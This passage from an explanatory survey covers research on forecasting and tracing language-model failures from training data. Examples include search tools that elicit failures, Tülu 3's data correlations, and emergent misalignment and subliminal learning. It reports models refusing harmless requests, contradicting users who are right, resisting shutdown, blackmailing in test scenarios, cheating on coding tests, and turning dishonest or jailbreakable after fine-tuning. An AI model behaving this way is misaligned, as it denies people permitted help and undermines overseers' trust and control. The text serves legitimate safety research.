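Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF, to find such cases. It needs no access to the model's parameters or training data, only the ability to send it prompts. Someone first writes a description of the failure to look for, such as contradicting a user who is right. The tool also needs a list of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions such as "the query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues took theirs from the prompts in an open post-training dataset. The search then repeats four steps:

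1. It draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. Another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 against the description of the failure. A score above 70 means a clear failure. The judge's instructions favour realistic prompts and surprising answers.
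4. The tool keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it. Attributes with more weight are more likely to come up in the next round.

Suppose the tool has kept three prompts, with scores of 90, 80 and 30. If the first two ask about an inventor and the third is in Russian, those attributes get weights of 170 and 30. With only these two attributes, the next round would draw "asks about an inventor" 85% of the time. A search usually converges after 5 to 15 rounds. Different searches end up with different kinds of prompt, so Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 in parallel and pooled the best results.

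They applied the tool to six leading models of the time and to Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The table gives the percentage of the 75 final prompts in each search that produced the failure.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Contradicting a user who is right | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
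| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 12 | 52 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 91 | 39 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 39 | 9 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 63 | 23 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 88 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 60 | 13 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 100 | 85 | 47 | 13 |

These percentages are shares of search outputs, not failure rates in ordinary use. With the usual settings, the tool would have tried tens of thousands of prompts before arriving at each set of 75. The 100% for Haiku means that the search found 75 harmless requests that Haiku refused. It doesn't measure how often users send such requests. A low figure may mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor, as Murray and colleagues say of the mathematics results. The search was also limited to combining attributes from one dataset's prompts.

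The failures were repeatable. Murray and colleagues rewrote the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. Outside mathematics, the failures generally occurred in tens of percent of the answers, and rewording the prompts reduced that rate only slightly.

Some triggers are nonetheless hard to describe. Haiku said no all 20 times to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Does 2+5 equal 7?" but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?" or to a version with 2+5 in brackets. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wording. A forecaster could flag simple sums as a weak spot without knowing which phrasings would cause the failure.

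The searches used bare prompts, but many products add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes, the failures became much rarer but did not disappear. Tests on bare prompts may therefore overstate how often these failures occur in a finished product.

### Tracing a failure to the training data

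Murray and colleagues used a second tool, TURF, to find training examples that might be responsible for a failure. This requires the training data, which Ai2 has released for Tülu 3. The model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that Ai2 fine-tuned on about 940,000 examples, before preference training and reinforcement learning.

To prepare the data, a language model describes every training prompt in ten short phrases and every training answer in ten more. TURF converts each phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then sorts the phrases about prompts into 25,000 groups, so "informal tone" and "casual register" are in the same group.

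The tracing starts from a prompt and a bad answer. One language model describes the answer in ten phrases without being told what was wrong with it, because a model that is told tends to write only that the answer "didn't follow instructions". A second model, which is told, picks the three phrases that best explain the failure. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar phrases about training answers, looks up the prompts that went with them, and counts how many of those prompts fall into each group (the hit count). The likely trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt whose group has the most hits.

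In one case, someone asked Tülu 3 to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, and it gave a long answer with code. "Mentions a programming concept" had 847 hits out of 1,000, "mentions Python" had 312 and "is in Korean" had 3.

A high hit count is weak evidence by itself. If most training prompts are in English, the attribute "is in English" will get many hits whatever the behaviour. Dividing the hit count by the number expected from the attribute's share of all prompts would correct for this, but TURF uses the raw count.

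TURF linked several of Tülu 3's failures to lopsided training data. For example, the model sometimes answers a language question with code when the question contains formal words. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of these uses are in a single set of coding problems.

Another failure involves LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In one set of mathematics problems, which makes up 6.8% of the data, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of answers use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it writes SymPy code it may also invent the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from elsewhere without changing their meaning, use of SymPy rose by 50% and accuracy fell, because the invented results were often wrong. The effect persisted after reinforcement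 learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

Formatting can also lower a model's score. In some of Tülu 3's training examples, the task is to extract information from a text and reply in a word or two. When Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions into the same format, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often without any working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed, so it's unlikely that the new format simply made the questions harder.

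Even very small groups of examples can cause errors. About 250 of Tülu 3's training prompts are questions about when someone invented something they did not invent, and the answers deny that the person invented it. The model learned to deny true facts when questions have the same format, for example that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Another 220 prompts teach the model that Ai2 made it, and it sometimes answers that Ai2 made other companies' models too.

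### Evidence that the data cause the failures

A hit count shows only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data. They varied the number of false inventions and added correctly answered questions about true inventions. Models denied true facts less often when the data had fewer false inventions or more true ones. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, as the examples were meant to teach them to do.

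The 250 examples were only part of the cause. They belong to a set of about 11,000 prompts that trains the model to push back against users. Leaving out the whole set lowered the general rate at which models denied true facts, which suggests that examples from different parts of the data reinforce each other.

A second experiment concerned the phrase "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training answers end with it, including 93% of the answers to mathematics prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2. Models trained without the phrase never used it. The other models used it more often when more of the two-part problems in their training data had it. In this case, a forecaster could have estimated both the direction and the size of the effect by counting those problems.

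### Scanning the data before training

TURF works backward from a failure that someone has already seen. To predict failures, a developer needs a way to search the data without knowing in advance what to look for. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many correspond to recognisable concepts. Jiang and colleagues run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and record which of about 61,500 labelled features become active.

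They then look for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance would suggest. For features *i* and *j*, the score is

ln[*p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*) *p*(*j*))] / −ln *p*(*i*, *j*)

where *p*(*i*) is the share of texts with feature *i* and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share with both. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. Two features that each appear in 2% of texts, and together in 1%, score 0.70. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, like "dog" and "pet", so the tool discards pairs whose labels have similar meanings.

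As a test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their tool recovered the combinations. When they asked a language model to read the texts and list correlations, it found the combinations only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

Jiang and colleagues also scanned 10,000 of Tülu 3's training examples and found that mathematics, lists and LaTeX in prompts often appeared with the word "hope" in answers. The word came from the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Murray and colleagues also studied. The model that wrote the examples had been given a formatting instruction that produced the phrase. Jiang and colleagues then tested Tülu 3 on new prompts and confirmed that it had learned the phrase. Tülu 3 even used it in answers to some coding questions that had several parts and mentioned a character.

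This prediction was made in advance, but the case was easy. A random sample of 10,000 examples would contain more than 1,000 with that phrase but only two or three of the 250 that led Tülu 3 to deny true facts, so it would probably miss the more harmful correlation. A scan of all the data would have a better chance of finding it, but there are about 1.9 billion possible pairs of features, and someone has to decide which of the surprising ones matter.

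Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, apply a similar method to preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with one marked as better. They test which features separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, since preference training will tend to strengthen those features whether or not the developer wants them. On Dolci, a widely used open dataset, the method indicated that training would weaken the model's safeguards. Models trained on Dolci were easier to jailbreak (that is, to get around their safety training) than after fine-tuning alone.

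### Auditing a data mix

These methods suggest a procedure that a developer could follow before training:

1. List the attributes of every prompt and the behaviours in every answer. Attributes should include format, length, language and wording as well as topic, because a model can use any of them as a signal.
2. Tabulate attributes against behaviours across the whole mix. The problem may be invisible in a single set. Code is the right answer to every prompt in a set of coding problems, so the link between "elucidate" and code looks harmless until someone checks where else the word appears.
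3. Flag the cells where an attribute nearly always goes with a behaviour that it should not determine. This takes judgement. Answering French prompts in French is an equally strong correlation and does no harm. Attributes that are easy to detect deserve priority, given the findings on availability. A high minimum count would be a mistake, since the 250 false inventions made up less than 0.03% of Tülu 3's data.
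4. Write counterexamples, which are prompts that have the attribute but call for a different behaviour. For the false inventions, these are questions about true ones.
5. Train a small model on the old and new mixes and compare them. Adding the attribute to ordinary prompts without changing their meaning, as Murray and colleagues did with LaTeX, shows how much it alters the model's behaviour. The test should also check that the intended behaviour survives.

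A small model is a reasonable stand-in for a larger one when looking for these correlations. The three sizes of Tülu 3, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on the same data. All three models had clearly learned the three correlations that Murray and colleagues compared across sizes, though the effect was most consistent in the smallest model.

Even a few counterexamples can greatly reduce the errors that a misleading correlation causes. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 mismatched pictures from Waterbirds, 5% of the training set, worst-group error rose from 25.1% to 66.6%. Removing the correlation altogether by giving each kind of bird an even split of backgrounds would require 4,315 new pictures, almost doubling the dataset. Roder and Schweighofer instead generated them automatically by pasting birds onto other backgrounds, which brought worst-group error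 down to about 8% even when the original training set had no mismatched pictures.

Showing the model the existing counterexamples more often is easier but less dependable. When Sagawa and colleagues drew equally from every group during training, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds but fell from 66.4% to 64.8% on a language task in which the model judged whether one sentence followed from another.

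If the unwanted behaviour appears in too much of the data to balance, a developer can change the training instead. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of a model's training prompts and tried four ways to stop the model learning them. The four methods were filtering out the parts of the data that showed the trait, asking for the trait in the training prompt so that the model would not adopt it generally, pushing the model's internal activity towards the trait during training, and subtracting a score for the trait from the reward. All four reduced the traits substantially in most cases, though filtering was less reliable for traits spread throughout an answer.

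Nobody yet knows how many of the flagged cells would lead to failures. Murray and colleagues started from known failures and looked for lopsided data behind them, so they did not count lopsided data that did no harm. An audit of 25,000 groups of prompt attributes could produce many false alarms, so for now it is more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting what will go wrong.

Murray and colleagues tested only single questions and answers, not long conversations. They traced failures only to the fine-tuning data, although Tülu 3 went through two further stages of training. During those stages, some of the learned correlations became stronger and others weaker. None that they tracked disappeared, but they could not find a rule that predicted the changes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers as it trains, so a developer cannot tabulate them in advance.

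## Predicting the side effects of fine-tuning data

A table of prompts against answers can only reveal behaviours that appear in some of the training answers. Fine-tuning can also cause side effects, which are changes in behaviour outside the domain of the data. A forecaster has to predict these from data about something else. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

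### Insecure code, number sequences and business skills

The insecure-code example comes from experiments that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't point out. The models then misbehaved across many unrelated topics, and the researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. Models with this problem have suggested stealing cargo from ships and inviting Hitler's cabinet to a historical dinner party, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on the research.

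Flawed code alone does not cause the effect. *Emergent misalignment and emergent alignment* describes a control experiment in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and the misalignment disappeared. The assistant still wrote flawed code, but to help a teacher rather than sabotage a customer. One explanation is the persona selection model, which Anthropic published in 2026, in which a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining and post-training picks out one of them. On this view, a forecaster should ask what sort of assistant would have written the training answers, as well as what those answers are about.

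Some side effects are even harder to predict from reading the data. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through data that never mention it. For example, if a teacher with a favourite animal writes only sequences of numbers, a student trained on them can acquire the same preference, even though someone reading the numbers could not tell which animal it was.

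Side effects also occur in commercial models. *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset Anthropic used to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the deployed model more dishonest. In response, Anthropic changed the post-training of the next version, Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new model is markedly more honest when it works as an agent, but somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, for example against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks robustness probably fell because Anthropic removed training on adversarial situations to avoid the dishonesty. If so, the data that made the model dishonest also made it more robust, and Anthropic could not remove the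 side effect without losing some of that robustness.

### Building a large set of examples

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to test a prediction method properly. Ye and colleagues built 6,575 more. They looked for datasets that make a model show a chosen behaviour more often, that read like ordinary post-training data, and whose effect a reader would not expect. The eight behaviours included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and speaking as if it were the nineteenth century.

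Each dataset has only about 150 prompts with answers, and Ye and colleagues used each one to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They produced the datasets in four ways:

- **Evolution.** A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets and generates data from each. The search keeps the best descriptions, and the language model makes small edits to them for the next round.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A model learns to rewrite the answers in real training data. Its reward for each example is an estimate of how far that example would push the target model towards the behaviour.
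- **Rewriting by a teacher.** A teacher model, with instructions to hold the trait, answers ordinary prompts. A keyword filter and a language model then remove every answer that mentions the trait or hints at it.
- **Selection.** The method starts with an existing dataset and keeps the answers whose probability rises most when the teacher has instructions to hold the trait.

The evolutionary search ranks descriptions by

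fitness = *b*^0.8 × *e*^0.2

where *b* combines the scores for naturalness and surprise, and *e* measures how strongly the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour. Doubling *b* raises the fitness by 74%, while doubling *e* raises it by only 15%. The search therefore favours datasets with a weak but well-hidden effect, and many of the side effects in the collection are modest.

A search of this kind can exploit the scoring model's weaknesses. Ye and colleagues therefore rescored the 9,119 candidates with stronger models that the search had not used, and kept the 6,575 that still raised the behaviour. One of these consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when someone criticises it.

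Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned five other models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour increased in all five. A developer could therefore fine-tune a small model and check it for side effects before training a large one. This check would be most useful for datasets whose effect no language model predicted by reading them, but it is less reliable for them. Of those datasets, 53% affected all five models, compared with 84% of those whose effect language models could predict.

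### Asking people and models to read the data

Ye and colleagues also tested how well machine-learning researchers could predict the side effects. They recruited 25 researchers and excluded four who failed an attention check. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. For each dataset, they could read up to 150 examples and had to choose which of the eight behaviours it would cause.

After the study, Ye and colleagues found that many datasets cause more than one of the behaviours. They therefore counted a prediction as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset caused, so a random guess would be right half the time. They also reported a stricter score, which counts only the behaviour the dataset was meant to cause.

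| | Any behaviour the dataset causes | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |

The 86% overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol did. When it did not name the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study cause. Someone who gave that answer for every dataset would have been right about that often and beaten the researchers. Ye and colleagues think this behaviour is so common because fine-tuning makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, where it used to give disclaimers. Answering "resisting shutdown" helps much less on the stricter score, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did far better than the researchers on it. However, larger language models were not always better at the task.

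These figures could understate what readers can do with ordinary data, because the search favoured datasets that fooled language models and the researchers spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each prediction. On the other hand, the researchers knew that every dataset caused at least one of eight behaviours. A developer who reads a new dataset has no such list and doesn't know whether the data has any side effects.

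### Forecasting whether a failure will appear

Language models do much worse when they have to predict whether a failure will appear at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question asks how likely it is that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular failure more common.

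To find out which failures emerged, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each failure, with one misaligned option per question. They counted a failure as emerging if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often than before, and by a larger margin than harmless fine-tuning would produce. Some datasets contained only examples of one failure in one field. Others were real post-training data with bad examples added or swapped in, at shares of 10%, 25% or 50%. They tested the forecasts on the five most capable models and on datasets they had kept out of the forecaster's training. Failures emerged in about 22% of these test cases.

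AUROC measures how well each forecaster ranked the cases. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The 17 leading language models tested scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effect of fine-tuning on themselves scored 0.448. These models were weaker than the other forecasters and may simply have been worse at forecasting, so their score doesn't show that they lack self-knowledge.

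Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into four measurements:

1. *α* is how often the failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs with other models and datasets.
2. *γ* is how consistently the new data push a model towards the failure. A language model searches the dataset and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. A second step scores the report against the failure.
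3. *B* is the highest such score for any of the failures, and so measures how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour in general.
4. *b* is how often the model chooses the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression then turns the four numbers into a probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*α* + *w*₂*γ* + *w*₃*B* + *w*₄*b*)))

The weights *w* come from the earlier runs. This method reached an AUROC of 0.801 and did better than predicting whatever had happened to most of the weaker models on the same data. This suggests that relying on a trial run with a small model may be risky.

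Of the two scores from reading the data, the regression relies almost entirely on *B*, which correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. The method therefore seems to work mainly by recognising data that will damage a model's behaviour in general, while the base rates indicate which failures are likely to follow. This fits emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data has broad effects.

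On a test set with equal numbers of cases where the failure did and did not emerge, the method was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate on both kinds of case and failures emerge in 22% of cases, only about 39% of its warnings would be correct, compared with about 89% of its predictions of no failure. A developer could use the warnings to decide what to test, but rejecting every dataset that triggered one would discard a lot of harmless data.

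Chen and colleagues also scored the probabilities by the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged, 0 if not), so lower is better. Their method scored 0.134, while always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. When they gave the same four measurements to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it for a probability, it ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its probabilities scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

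The results cover only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples, and choosing a bad answer from a list is different from misbehaving in a conversation.

### Measuring traits inside the model

Reading the data is unlikely to reveal a trait that passes through number sequences, but a forecaster with access to the model's internal activity can look for the trait there. When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text up to that point as a long list of numbers, called activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that some character traits correspond to directions in the space of these activations, and called these directions persona vectors.

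Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one. The model answers the same questions under two prompts, one that calls for the trait and one that calls for its opposite. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or fail to show what the prompt called for. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers:

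*v* = *h̄*₊ − *h̄*₋

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations makes the model show the trait more strongly. To predict a side effect, a forecaster can measure how far the training answers lie along this direction. Some prompts draw sycophantic answers from the model already, and training on similar answers would change little. The forecaster should therefore subtract the average for the model's own answers to the same prompts, which gives the projection difference:

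Δ = (*h̄*_data − *h̄*_own) · *v* / ‖*v*‖

A positive value means the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers would, so fine-tuning on them should strengthen the trait.

This only works if the direction keeps its meaning as training continues, and some evidence suggests it does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour barely emerged even by the end. Early vectors could also steer the finished assistant. However, the experiments test whether a vector can produce a trait, which is easier than predicting how much of the trait a dataset will add. Different ways of prompting for a trait also brought out different aspects of it, so two forecasters measuring "evil"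 may be measuring somewhat different things.

### Injecting the data into an untrained model

A persona vector has to be made for each trait in advance. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, instead summarise the whole dataset and add the summary to the model's activations while it answers test questions. They run each training example through the model and record the activations *h* at its last token (a token is a word or part of a word). For each layer *l*, they average these over the *n* examples:

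*h̄*⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *h*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

Then they ask the model a question, such as what its favourite animal is, and change its activations *a* at every layer to

*ã*⁽ˡ⁾ = *a*⁽ˡ⁾ + *α* *h̄*⁽ˡ⁾

Here *α* scales the strength of the injection, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model's answers with the injection serve as the forecast of how it would answer after fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on datasets designed to create a preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. People and language models had removed any example that seemed related to the preference. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected the remaining bias. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target as its favourite.

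| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method predicted an increase of about 12 points, almost the same as for pandas, but the actual increase was more than five times as large. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the model's preference fell. Ordinary data with no planted bias also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so this fine-tuning probably causes most of the fall regardless of the bias. Injecting average activations did not reproduce the fall.

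Even for the good forecasts, Wang and colleagues tried values of *α* between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. Someone who had not yet fine-tuned the model would not know which value was best, and the predicted rate can change sharply with *α*. In a test with 32 examples from the Reagan dataset, it was 18.8% at *α* = 1, 21.4% at 2 and 3.2% at 3. At high values, the model starts to produce repetitive nonsense. A fair test would choose *α* using some datasets and then make forecasts for others.

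The method had similar trouble with safety. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of a set of adversarial prompts. For harmless instruction-following data with no safety content, the method predicted 52.1%, and the actual rate after fine-tuning was 44.9%. For secure code, it predicted 45.1%, and the actual rate was 47.9%. It correctly predicted an increase in both cases but ranked the two datasets in the wrong order, which would mislead a developer who had to choose between them.

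Its main advantage is speed. On Qwen3-14B, a forecast took about 450 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. But even the longest fine-tuning run took only 42 minutes, so a developer with a dataset this small could train the model and test it. The time saved would matter more for a large dataset, where the method is less proven. Every example in the preference datasets came from a source with the bias, and Wang and colleagues did not test mixtures with ordinary data, where averaging might dilute the signal.

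### What models learn from text about AI

Pretraining data can have side effects too. Much internet text about AI describes systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from this text may come to expect AI assistants to behave this way, and then behave this way itself when told that it is an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixes of text.

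Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the training data for one model. For two others, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, that made up about 1% of the training text. AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations in one set of documents and badly in the other. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios that came from articles, but not those that came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

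| Pretraining data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the models trained on ordinary text, alone or with extra documents about misaligned AI, were not far from choosing at random. The documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios and persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

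The documents about misaligned AI made the base model slightly worse on the article scenarios, but after post-training that model did better than the model trained on ordinary text. A forecaster who tested only the base models would have predicted the opposite. The reversal may have happened because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has a clearer idea of it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether the effect extends to more realistic situations. The researchers trained copies of a pretrained model, similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini, on about 340 million tokens of either the aligned or the misaligned documents from Tice and colleagues. They then gave these copies, and one trained on neither set, the same reasoning training. They left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect.

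The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' scenarios, though the differences were smaller. On most chat tests, the model with aligned documents did about as well as the one with misaligned documents, and both did at least as well as the model with neither. On agentic tests, such as coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

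This may be partly because Tice and colleagues used about 16 times as many tokens of synthetic text and added most of them during pretraining. But the order of the results suggests that documents about AI mainly affect behaviour in situations like those they describe. A forecaster could use the documents to predict answers to questions about similar situations, but there is little evidence that they predict what an agent will do when carrying out tasks.

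### Why removing suspected examples often fails

Forecasts that identify suspicious training examples can be used to filter the data. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real post-training dataset. They had a language model remove examples with the help of their forecasts, then fine-tuned four models on the rest. On multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning on the filtered data added less misalignment than fine-tuning on all of it, but the results were mixed when compared with removing the same number of examples at random. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the advantage over no filtering was within the margin of error.

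In an informal report, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied habits that Gemini 3 Flash has after supervised fine-tuning, including date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team fine-tuned the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3 and varied which model had written the answers. Both habits persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from the models that wrote Olmo's original answers. Since the prompts were the same each time, the difference must have come from the answers.

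To find the prompts that mattered, the team selected the 734 for which at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. When they replaced Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's, the date confusion went away. When they put Gemini's answers to the same prompts into the dataset with Olmo's answers, it appeared. But deleting the prompts from the dataset with Gemini's answers had almost no effect. The team got the same results for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

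Deleting an example still leaves the teacher's other answers in the data, and these may show a milder form of the habit or suggest the same kind of character. Replacing the answer gives the model an example of different behaviour in the relevant situation. The team has not established which of these explanations is right. Subliminal learning is unlikely to be the cause, since it is thought to require a teacher and student that started from the same parameters, and these did not. Other results also suggest that replacing or adding examples works better than deleting them. Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices far more by adding documents about aligned AI than by removing discussion of AI. In Ye and colleagues' collection, many of the datasets that a teacher rewrote still passed on its trait after a filter had removed every answer that hinted at it.

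Methods that trace a behaviour to single training examples can miss a habit that many similar examples cause together. These methods usually estimate how the behaviour would change without a given example. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 similar examples and any 500 of them are enough to produce a habit. Removing one example changes nothing, so each gets an influence of zero. A developer would have to remove more than 4,500 of them to see any effect.

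Some real habits change gradually with the training data. When the Google DeepMind team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini's answers. In such cases, each example may have some influence, but too little to measure reliably. Blackmail was closer to all-or-nothing. Several groups of Gemini's answers could raise the blackmail rate, including the answers to 89 prompts about refusals, which made up less than 1% of the data.

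Tracing works better when the cause is narrow, as with the false inventions that taught Tülu 3 to deny true facts. For broader habits, it may be more useful to record which model wrote each training answer and test that model for the habit. In the Google DeepMind experiments, students tended to confuse dates or blackmail more often when their teachers did. The teachers' rates didn't predict the students' exact rates well, since students were less confused about dates than their teachers but blackmailed more. The teachers' rates also didn't help predict a third habit, expressing distress when repeatedly told they were wrong. That habit weakened when the prompts changed, but which model had written the answers made little difference.

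## Searching held-out data for groups of errors

After training, a developer can run the model on labelled held-out examples and look for what its errors have in common. This can reveal weaknesses that counting training examples would miss because nobody recorded the relevant property.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The dataset doesn't record drains, so the radiologist labelled them by hand in the test set. The model's AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

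The overall score looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, which meant doctors had already found and treated them. The model did worst on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a collapsed lung can kill if left untreated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. An expert can list the important subgroups in advance and label them all. This worked for hip fractures, where a model caught 98.1% of cases overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. An expert can also read the errors and look for a pattern, which is how the radiologist found the drains. Finally, a simple clustering algorithm can group the images. On the collapsed-lung images, 17% of the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster. The same algorithm failed on X-rays of limbs, where the two clusters had nearly equal shares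 of images with metal implants.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models, which handle both images and text, can also fail on particular diagnoses while their average accuracy looks fine.

### What the search is looking for

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, by Yu and colleagues, states the problem formally. Given a trained model and a held-out dataset, find a slice *S* for which

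average loss in *S* > average loss overall + *ε*

and which is as coherent as possible. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. With an overall error rate of 4% and a margin *ε* of five percentage points, a slice would need an error rate above 9%.

The second condition is harder to define, because researchers mean different things by coherence. Some call a slice coherent if a person can name what its members share. Others require its errors to have the same cause, and others require its examples to lie close together in some representation of the data. A slice can meet one definition but not another, and the definitions lead to different algorithms.

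### Searching recorded attributes

If the data include attributes, such as a patient's age or the length of a prompt, an algorithm can test combinations of them. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, which starts with single-condition slices and then adds conditions one at a time. It keeps a slice if the model's loss there is much higher than elsewhere and the difference is statistically significant.

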